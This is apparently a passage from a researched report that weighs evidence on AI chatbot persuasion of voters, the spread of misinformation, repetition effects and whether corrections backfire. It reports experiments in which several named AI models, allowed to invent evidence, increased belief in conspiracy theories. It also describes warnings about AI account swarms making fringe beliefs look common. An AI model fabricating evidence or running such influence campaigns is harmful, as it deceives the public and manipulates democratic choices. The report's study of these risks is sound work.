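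Models differ in that willingness. In a fourth study, the researchers gave newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. The researchers had them draft a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, the share rose by less than 10 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. A chatbot might therefore convince people of a falsehood without getting them to promote it, which would slow its spread.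 The posts were drafts, though, so we don't know what people would have shared.

### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of real candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, people rated the candidates from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated the candidates again. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. According to Science in Poland, this is about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. About a third of the chatbot effect remained after a month, according to the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

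The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, with average shifts of ten points before the 2025 elections, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Canadian effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts and data, which supports the explanation that the chatbot persuades people mostly by giving them information.

Scientific American reported that the largest shift came from an experiment with only 500 people, who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Few voters would have had firm opinions on the measure. That experiment is a more useful guide to a referendum than the presidential one, because voters are less familiar with most referendum questions than with Donald Trump.

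In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models may have more information about one side than the other. The models could then spread more inaccuracies for one side even when instructed to be truthful.

### Chatbots against people

Sceptics can cite *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found that AI was more persuasive than humans by only 0.02 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation, and several used GPT-3. The results also varied so much between studies that the average describes few of them.

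A year later, *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to find and combine studies on the same question. This time AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.14 SD. The agents wrongly included a study that measured which messages people preferred, and they missed some studies from the original analysis, so the new figure is not clearly a better estimate than the old one. Matching human persuasiveness would be enough for most AI threat models, because one operator can run millions of conversations at once.

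Recent models have been much more persuasive than the humans they were compared with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader, including elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they were trying to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

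| Human persuaders | Opinion change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters improved slightly, but the change could be due to chance, and they still trailed by 4.1 points.

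The AI lost its lead over these debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limits changed more than the number of claims, so the experiment can't prove that the claims were responsible for the AI's advantage. But across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of words did.

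The researchers suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular listener. The last reason would help explain why personalization adds so little to a chatbot's effect, since a chatbot that can offer 37 claims doesn't need to predict which one will work.

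The comparison covers only text conversations between strangers. A friend or a doctor may be far more persuasive than a champion debater, and some people may be more persuasive face to face.

### From opinion to action

*Artificial Influence* assumes that persuasion is most dangerous when it changes attitudes, because attitudes closely reflect what people do. The petition experiments cast doubt on this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across 15 conditions, people's opinions changed more when they said they had learned more from the conversation (r = 0.87), but learning had no clear relationship with signing. Facts about the issue produced one of the largest changes in opinion but the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 percentage points. The largest increase in signatures, 23.7 points, came from a model that could combine all the strategies.

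AI was also persuasive when real money was involved. In their last experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI used facts as well, but these were about what a donation would achieve rather than about the problem in general.

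Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are easy, so persuading people to do them doesn't show that a chatbot can get someone to vote for a party they dislike.

### Paid, attentive and eager to please?

Because of these experiments, the threat model's claim that people accept what a chatbot argues no longer depends on the older research on social influence. Even if Asch's and Milgram's results all failed to replicate, people would still have changed their opinions after talking to GPT-4o. Threats that rely on fake crowds still depend on the older research, because a conversation with one chatbot doesn't test conformity.

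The new evidence has its own weaknesses. Nearly all the participants were paid volunteers from online panels, and people who would never join such a study may respond differently. Payment also makes participants more attentive. In the experiments with 76,977 people, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet conversations averaged seven. This suggests that they were interested, but they had already set aside the time. If chatbots persuade by presenting many facts, attention should matter a great deal, since people who skim the replies take in fewer facts. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is a further reason for caution, because eight weeks of hidden argument had a small effect.

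Participants may also guess what the researchers want and oblige them. In the election experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Some of the measured change could therefore be politeness, but probably not most of it. Politeness can't easily explain why AI did better than human debaters, because people answered the same questions after both kinds of conversation and didn't know whether they had talked to an AI or a human. Costello and colleagues add that people who wanted to please the researchers should have been as willing to share a conspiracy theory as to believe it, and they weren't.

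The strongest evidence that people had really changed their minds comes from a follow-up to the experiments with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, when few would have had any reason to pretend they had been persuaded. Those who had talked to an AI still differed from the control group by 1.9 points, compared with 12.9 points straight after the conversation. Human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The genuine change on the day was probably at least 1.9 points. The follow-up can't show whether the rest was also genuine and faded, or whether some of it was never real.

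Because the effect fades so quickly, an operator who wanted to swing a referendum would do far better to wait until the last few days. Suppose that 15% of voters, the share who planned to seek political information from a chatbot, each had one such conversation. If they responded as the participants did, average opinion across all voters would move by about 1.9 points immediately (0.15 × 12.9) but by only 0.3 points several months later (0.15 × 1.9). These are points of agreement and would not translate directly into votes.

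## How readily people believe false information

Many warnings about AI assume that the public falls for lies easily, although someone using AI could win a referendum without lying. The usual term, "susceptibility to misinformation", covers seeing a false claim, believing it, sharing it and acting on it. People see many claims they don't believe, share some they have hardly thought about, and believe some that never affect what they do. Yet writers often cite evidence about one of these as if it settled the others.

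### How fast false stories spread

The most famous finding in this field is about sharing. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each made up of a tweet and all the retweets that descended from it. Fact-checking organizations had ruled on every story. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000 people in one cascade, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Removing automated accounts did not eliminate the difference.

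*AI-driven disinformation*, a policy paper, cites this result as evidence of "a fundamental vulnerability in the online information ecosystem". The result offers limited support for such a broad claim, because it is based on retweets and nobody asked the people who shared the stories whether they believed them.

The comparison also covered only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which leaves out the large amount of accurate news that nobody disputes. Vosoughi and colleagues had three students judge the accuracy of another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined, and found nearly the same pattern. The fact-checkers' choice of stories therefore probably didn't create the difference, but the second sample also consisted of rumours rather than ordinary news.

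The researchers also measured cascades rather than whole stories, which can understate how far true stories spread. A larger share of true stories than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades. For example, 2,000 people might independently tweet a true newspaper report, with each tweet reaching 50 others, while a false story reaches 20,000 people through one tweet. The true story may then have five times the audience, even though each of its cascades is small. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours had more shares each than false ones, although Vosoughi and colleagues consider it too small and too early to be definitive.

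Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. According to Stanford News (2021), they could not tell the two apart by the shape of their spread. Their paper, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), concludes that true and false news probably spread in much the same way and differ mainly in how infectious they are. A platform therefore can't pick out false stories by looking for unusually long chains of retweets.

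### Who sees fake news

A story can spread fast and still reach few people. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and estimated what had appeared in each person's feed. They counted any link to an outlet without ordinary editorial standards as fake news, whether or not the story itself was false. Just 1% of people accounted for 80% of the exposure to these outlets, and 0.1% for nearly 80% of the sharing. Among everyone else, fake news made up 1.18% of the political links in the average feed. If people notice one link in 20, they would have noticed about ten fake news links in the last month of the campaign.

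*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) showed that the figure for sharing was not a fluke of the earlier panel, in which 0.1% was only about 16 people. Among 664,391 voters during the 2020 election, 2,107, or 0.3%, had shared 80% of the fake news.

About 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter followed at least one of these few supersharers, who supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many such accounts were partly automated, but the later study estimated that at most 7.1% were bots. The rest seem to have been people, 58 years old on average, who retweeted persistently by hand. Software could easily do the same, but it might not attract the same followers, some of whom probably know the supersharer personally.

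Estimates of exposure also depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review, lists one study in which fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, including television, and another in which 44.3% of Americans visited an untrustworthy website around the 2016 election. Both can be true if many people each see a little fake news. News of any kind made up only about 14% of the media diet in the first study, so fake news was about 1% of the news people consumed.

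Studies that classify outlets miss false claims that a president makes on a mainstream channel or that people pass on in private messages. But they do show that websites specializing in fake news mostly reached the people who already followed politics most closely. People with ten times as many political links in their feeds got twice as large a share of those links from fake news outlets. An operator looking for undecided voters would find few of them among these sites' readers.

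### Why repetition makes claims seem true

The illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement to be truer if they have seen or heard it before, has held up unusually well. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure statements and later rate how true some of those statements and some new ones are. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

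*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found significant results in 96% of studies, which gave reason to be suspicious of this literature. Small studies did report larger effects, a common symptom of publication bias. The average effect after correcting for this was 0.37 SD, but it varied widely with the conditions.

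| Studies included | Effect of repetition on perceived truth (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| More than a week between first reading and rating | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| Participants judged the truth at first reading | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| A cue at first reading marked the statement as false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

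Publication bias can't explain away the illusory truth effect, because the effect also appeared in a Registered Report, a study that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), 567 participants rated the truth of statements on a seven-point scale, giving repeated statements an average of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect shrank over time but was still there after a month.

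Repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, even when they have relevant knowledge or are paid to be accurate. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar effect among people who already hold an opposing view.

Most experiments use trivia, as *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes, and people rarely have a stake in trivia. The effect of repetition on belief in headlines, 0.17 SD, is a better guide to politics. An effect that size would move a headline from the 50th to about the 57th percentile of perceived truth, and repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable. Nearly all the experiments also had each participant rate repeated and new statements side by side, which may make the difference more noticeable than in everyday life. Only five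 of the 366 estimates came from experiments that gave repeated and new statements to different people.

An operator with an AI system could easily repeat a claim endlessly, but doing so would not be very useful. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times. Belief kept rising, but the second encounter had the largest effect and each further one added less. A thousand accounts repeating a claim to the same readers would therefore be little more persuasive than a handful, and the operator would do better to show the claim twice to many people.

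### Telling true news from false

People rate true headlines as more accurate than false ones, so they don't simply believe whatever they read. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged real headlines, some of which fact-checkers had found to be false. The difference in ratings was 1.12 standard deviations. If ratings follow bell curves, a true headline picked at random would be rated more accurate than a false one about 79% of the time.

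People can be wrong by believing a falsehood or by doubting a truth. Someone who accepts half of the true headlines and a fifth of the false ones is wrong about 50% of the true news and 20% of the false news, and so errs more by doubting. Pfänder and Altay found that people erred in this direction on average, though the effect was small (0.32 SD). People were too sceptical of headlines that favoured the other political side, but showed no clear bias towards belief or doubt for headlines that favoured their own.

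Another meta-analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024), found no such bias. Mubashir Sultan and colleagues analysed individual answers from 31 American experiments, in which people correctly judged about 69% of true headlines and 67% of false ones.

The choice of headlines probably matters more than the choice of statistics. Researchers usually take false headlines from fact-checking websites, which may favour claims that are clearly false. Three of the papers in Pfänder and Altay's review instead used headlines collected from news outlets as they appeared. In those studies, people were worse at telling true from false and erred mainly by believing too much. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the public is gullible or cynical in general. People are good at spotting the kind of falsehood that fact-checkers list, but worse at judging fresh, ambiguous claims, which are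 the kind a competent propagandist would write.

Doubting true news may still do more damage to public knowledge than believing false news, because true news is much more common. If 95 of every 100 stories are true and people misjudge 30% of each kind, they will reject about 28 true stories and accept one or two false ones. But this counts every mistake equally, and believing one false story about a rigged vote could matter more than doubting 28 true reports about road works.

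Belief in false information and the sharing of it need separate evidence, because a group that shares more of it may not be more easily fooled. Sultan and colleagues found that older people were better than younger people at telling true headlines from false ones. Yet the supersharers on Twitter were on average 17 years older than the other voters in the panel.

Experiments in which people judge headlines may be a poor guide to how readily people believe chatbots. Pfänder and Altay suggest that, outside experiments, people protect themselves from false information mostly by avoiding sources they distrust. That offers little protection against a chatbot's false statements, which come from the same source as its accurate ones.

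### Inattention or loyalty?

People sometimes share things they could recognize as false. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues asked some Americans whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would share them. The first group judged true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was willing to share true headlines only 6 points more often. *How Personal Values Count in Misleading News Sharing with Moral Content* describes the same experiment and adds that a headline's politics predicted sharing much better than it predicted belief.

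Pennycook and Rand argue that people share false information through inattention: they care about accuracy, but social media distracts them with other concerns, such as what their friends will enjoy. If so, reminding people about accuracy should help. When the two researchers pooled 20 of their experiments in 2022, prompts to think about accuracy had reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the comparison group. In an independent replication, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found no significant effect in their first round of data and only a small one after collecting a second. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, conclude that such prompts help people recognize false content but have minimal impact on whether they share it.

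The rival explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people evaluate evidence to reach the conclusion they want. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, argue that people often have goals other than accuracy, and that on divisive issues they would rather protect their identity and their standing with friends. The article offers propositions for others to test rather than new data.

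The best-known experiment on this side is Dan Kahan's study of "motivated numeracy". Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a small table of results. Some participants were told the results came from a test of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More users improved only because there were more of them. The improvement rate was 75% among users and 84% among non-users, so the cream seemed to do harm. People who were good with numbers usually saw this. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. In that version, people who were good with numbers did much better only when the right answer suited their politics, so political division was greatest among the most numerate.

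This suggested that education could make polarization worse. The idea became very popular, but the finding behind it has not replicated well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not clearly reproduce the effect of numeracy. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. In a Swedish experiment on refugees and crime, people were 18 to 20 percentage points better at reading a table when it suited their outlook, but numerate people were less biased than others. Data from Sultan and colleagues give the idea some support, because the more analytical people favoured congenial headlines more strongly.

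The simpler claim, that people judge evidence more favourably when it supports their views, has held up much better, but loyalty to their side may not be the reason. Someone who has read a lot about gun laws may reasonably double-check a table that contradicts what they have read. Researchers can help separate loyalty from prior knowledge by paying people for correct answers, which changes their motivation without changing what they know. When Steve Rathje and others tried this in 2023, the partisan gap in judging headlines shrank by about 30%, mainly because people accepted more true news that favoured the other side. Motivation therefore accounted for some of the gap, but perhaps less than half.

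Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4o's success in promoting conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. The participants were paying attention, and few had a position to defend. Most likely, they heard a plausible case on a subject they knew little about and could not check it as they went. Reminders to think about accuracy would do little to help people in that situation.

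### How much harm does it do?

In June 2024, *Nature* published two articles that took opposite sides. In one, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argued that public debate exaggerates how much false and inflammatory content the average person sees, how much algorithms are to blame for that exposure, and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarization. In their account, exposure is low and concentrated among a fringe who seek out such content. They want platforms to focus on that fringe, and researchers to study countries outside North America and Western Europe more closely.

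Ullrich Ecker, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues replied to this line of thinking in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. They pointed to the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American election, which helped bring a crowd to the Capitol. Even a small fringe is dangerous if its members storm a parliament. They also objected to narrow definitions of misinformation, because misleading content can do harm without being strictly false.

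The two sides disagree more about what to count than about the data. The election fraud claim came from a sitting president and ran on television, so a study of fake news websites would miss most of its audience. An average also can't show whether the extremes are dangerous, as Budak and colleagues accept.

In a study published in *Science* the same year, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used survey experiments to estimate how strongly different stories about Covid vaccines discouraged vaccination, then multiplied each estimate by the number of Americans who had seen the story on Facebook in early 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false drew 8.7 million views, 0.3% of all views of vaccine links, and lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about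 46 times as much. One of the most viewed, from the *Chicago Tribune*, accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination. This pattern fits what both Budak and colleagues and Ecker and colleagues would expect, because outright falsehoods did little harm when few people saw them and true but misleading stories did a lot.

These estimates, however, measure whether people intend to get vaccinated, not whether they do. Lee and Albarracín report that beliefs and behaviour correlate at only 0.17 on average. The correlation is higher, at about 0.30, for beliefs about what an action will lead to, such as "this vaccine causes severe side effects", and lower, at about 0.12, for beliefs that something exists or happened, including conspiracy theories. They attribute the difference to the several extra steps of reasoning a person needs to get from "drug companies invented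 the pandemic" to refusing a vaccine. In a referendum, a false claim that a yes vote will double people's rent should therefore be more dangerous than a false claim about a secret society behind the campaign.

Repeating headlines seems to have little effect on behaviour. If repetition raises belief by 0.17 SD and belief correlates with behaviour at 0.17, the effect on behaviour is about 0.03 SD, even if the whole correlation is causal. For beliefs about consequences, it would be about 0.05 SD. A campaign that used only repetition would need a very close vote to change the result.

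### Would cheaper lies find more believers?

Generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that this should have little effect. False stories were already cheap and plentiful, and most people saw few of them because they preferred mainstream news. If demand limits how many false stories people see, extra ones only compete for the same small audience. More convincing fakes shouldn't make much difference either, since crude ones, such as a real photograph with a false caption, already satisfy people who want to believe them. Reliable publishers can also use the same tools.

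Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports those who think fears of AI disinformation are exaggerated. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and no sign that they changed any result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and concluded that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that content similar to the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. In India, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard found AI-made material in only about 1% of viral WhatsApp messages. But these findings cover the tools of 2023 and 2024, and convincing video has since become much easier to make.

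In a 2025 study, Morgan Wack and colleagues followed a website with ties to Russia that began using an OpenAI model to write its articles. The site then published more, on a wider range of subjects, and readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This confirms that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but it doesn't show that AI enlarges the audience. Also in 2025, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs compared AI-made posts with other posts in a set of 91,452 that X users had flagged as misleading. The AI-made posts came from smaller accounts but were still more likely to go viral, which counts against the view that the supply of false information makes no difference. They were also more often entertaining and slightly less believable, so much of their success may have come from people who enjoyed them without being fooled.

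The demand argument is weakest where people don't choose the source of the false claim. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may get misinformation without seeking it. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests, up from 18% a year earlier. Some of its questions were leading or deliberately malicious, so ordinary users would see a lower rate. Other researchers who tested chatbots on Kremlin claims that year found that about 5% of answers repeated them, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had covered little. A larger supply of misinformation can matter a great deal on such subjects, because a few dozen invented articles may be all there is to find.

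Supplying more false information might also increase demand for it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of AI accounts with lasting identities could infiltrate communities and make a fringe belief look like common sense. A claim that seems to come from neighbours can spread even among people who don't seek out fake news. This version of the threat depends on conformity as well as belief, and the case for it so far rests more on what the technology could do than on measured effects.

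Finally, AI fakes may do harm by making people doubt what is real, which Pfänder and Altay found to be slightly more common than believing what is false. The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* let economists test this on its readers. Among those who took a quiz showing how hard it is to tell AI-made images from real photographs, trust in news fell by 0.1 SD, including trust in the newspaper itself. But they then visited its website 2.5% more often and were slightly more likely to still subscribe five months later. Fear of fakes raised the demand for reliable news among these readers, who already paid for a serious newspaper. The experiment didn't test its effect on the many people who read no news.

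## Whether corrections backfire and warnings protect

False beliefs do less harm if someone corrects them in time. The persuasion threat model assumes that corrections fail, and for years the best-known reason to expect this was the backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly. If corrections routinely did this, journalists who corrected an AI-run campaign's false claims would be helping the campaign.

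### Five experiments with students

Nyhan and Reifler made the backfire effect famous with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005, they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without this correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. For the other students, the figures were 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

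Nyhan and Reifler suggested that corrections can backfire because people mentally argue against those they dislike, and can end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with. But their five experiments gave mixed results.

| False or unsupported claim | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Backfire among conservatives |
| The same claim, with simpler wording (2006) | Conservatives believed it less |
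| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Backfire among conservatives (36% agreed without the correction, 67% with it) |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Moderates and conservatives believed it less, with no significant change among liberals |
| America fought in Afghanistan for the sake of a gas pipeline | No significant effect |

The second Iraq experiment reversed the result of the first. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by then, or that the new wording left less room for argument. They looked for backfire among the conservatives who still considered Iraq the country's biggest problem, but there were only eight, and the effect just missed statistical significance.

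The groups in the first experiment were small too. If about half of the 33 conservatives read the correction, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 32-point rise runs from roughly 0 to 64 points. The researchers' own test, which used all 130 students and a five-point scale of agreement, gave a statistically significant result.

They concluded only that corrections can sometimes strengthen a misperception in the group most inclined to hold it. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, describes how many people took this to mean that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive. ABC News, for example, summarized the study as showing that people ignore facts that contradict their beliefs or twist them to support their positions.

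### Attempts to find it again

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues, including polarized issues where they would most expect backfire, with more than 10,100 people. Participants read misleading statements by politicians from both main parties, and corrections of them. No correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy among liberals on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%.

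Nyhan and Reifler (2015) told a representative sample of Americans that the flu vaccine can't give people the flu, and the correction seemed to make those who worried most about side effects less willing to have the vaccine. Kathryn Haglin repeated the experiment with the same correction in *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) and found no backfire. Her result counts against the flu study but does not test the one about Iraq.

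Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter in an experiment that corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever presidential candidate they supported. Nyhan now considers backfire effects "extremely rare in practice". Researchers rarely argue so plainly against the common reading of their own famous findings, so his view makes the case against a general backfire effect much stronger.

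### Worldview and familiarity

All these experiments concern worldview backfire, in which people defend a belief because the correction threatens their politics or values. A second kind, familiarity backfire, would not require that motive. To deny that a vaccine alters DNA, a fact-checker has to repeat the claim. Since people tend to believe statements they have encountered before, the denial might make the false claim more believable once they forget that it was denied.

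The evidence for familiarity backfire was weak from the start. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), a review of both kinds of backfire, traces the idea to an unpublished study in which people who read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine came to view vaccination less favourably. Other researchers could not replicate the result. A later experiment by Sara Pluviano and colleagues also seemed to show that belief in vaccine myths grew after a correction. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated that experiment with better measures in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) and found that corrections did not increase belief in the myths, either immediately or a week later.

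A correction might still plant a false claim in the minds of people who had never heard it. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found a small effect like this in the first experiment of *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), but further testing did not generally confirm it. In 2021, Kevin Autry and Shea Duarte also reported that corrections backfired when participants had not seen the original claim. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) suggests that the corrections may have backfired simply because they were odd. For example, customers who see a restaurant sign denying that there are rats in the kitchen will reasonably wonder why it is there.

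Repeating the false claim may even make a correction more effective. Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), in *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, tracked the eyes of 52 students as they read true headlines that corrected false ones. When students saw the false headline again, labelled as false, before reading the correction, they looked at the crucial true details sooner, remembered the correction better and believed the false headline less. Fact-checkers who avoid mentioning the false claim may therefore weaken their corrections.

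### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

Suppose a woman's real belief in a claim is 4 out of 10, but she has never thought much about it, so her answers vary by a couple of points from day to day. On the first day she answers 2. A correction then lowers her real belief to 3, but on the second day she happens to answer 4. A researcher could count her as a case of backfire because her rating rose by two points, even though her belief fell. People whose first answer was unusually low are especially likely to give a higher one next time, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

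*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation in two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. Some read a correction of each claim after first rating it. Others read no corrections, so changes in their ratings showed how reliable each question was.

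Belief rose by two or more points in about 13% of cases in the first experiment and 14% in the second among people who had read corrections, compared with 24% and 25% among those who had not. No single claim was significantly more likely to gain belief after a correction than without one. Corrections appeared to backfire more often on questions that people answered less consistently (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73). They did not backfire more often on claims that people considered important or had believed strongly, which counts against the usual account of worldview backfire.

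These correlations rest on only 21 claims. Inconsistent answers can also reflect unsettled views rather than measurement error.

Regression to the mean can't explain the Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler compared randomly assigned groups, each asked once, rather than the same people before and after. But an unreliable question and a small subgroup can still produce a large difference by chance. In their review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Backfire appeared in 37% of results based on one question and 8% of those based on several.

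The subgroups also changed from study to study. Researchers reported worldview backfire in politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, in Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and in right-wing participants who were paying attention. If a correction had no effect and researchers checked ten separate subgroups, each with a 2.5% chance of falsely showing backfire, they would see backfire in at least one subgroup about 22% of the time.

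### Might it still happen in some conditions?

Some psychologists still think that corrections do backfire, but rarely. One argument is that most experiments recruit ordinary volunteers and correct claims that few of them care about, while corrections should backfire among people whose identity is at stake. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, for instance, did not specifically recruit committed conspiracy theorists.

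Who makes the correction may also matter. Nieman Lab reported on experiments by Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris and colleagues in which people became more entrenched when the fact-check came from someone in the opposing political camp. J.M. Berger, a writer on extremism, reports that fact-checks had a small benefit overall but that those from political opponents were 52% more likely to backfire.

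That percentage may exaggerate the danger. In experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who received no correction were nearly twice as likely to show a rise in belief as people who did. If people ignore an opponent's correction, more of their belief ratings will drift upwards than after a correction they accept. The opponent's correction will then seem to backfire more often, even if it strengthened no one's belief. Whether such corrections backfire or are just ignored, an operator would benefit if only the other side's politicians answered its claims.

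In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) looked for backfire on topics chosen to provoke it. They showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa real posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, including some about transgender athletes and security threats, and questioned them again after the Games. People who had seen a false claim fact-checked did not believe it measurably more (0.048 SD), but they thought slightly more of their fellow citizens would believe it (0.125 SD). Fake crowds persuade by making a view seem common, so a fact-check could unintentionally make them slightly more persuasive.

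### Why corrected beliefs survive

Many false beliefs survive years of correction. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Such beliefs must persist for some other reason if backfire isn't the cause.

False beliefs persist partly because the effects of corrections fade. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 belief was back to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to politicians and friendly media, who keep repeating the false claim after the correction has left the news.

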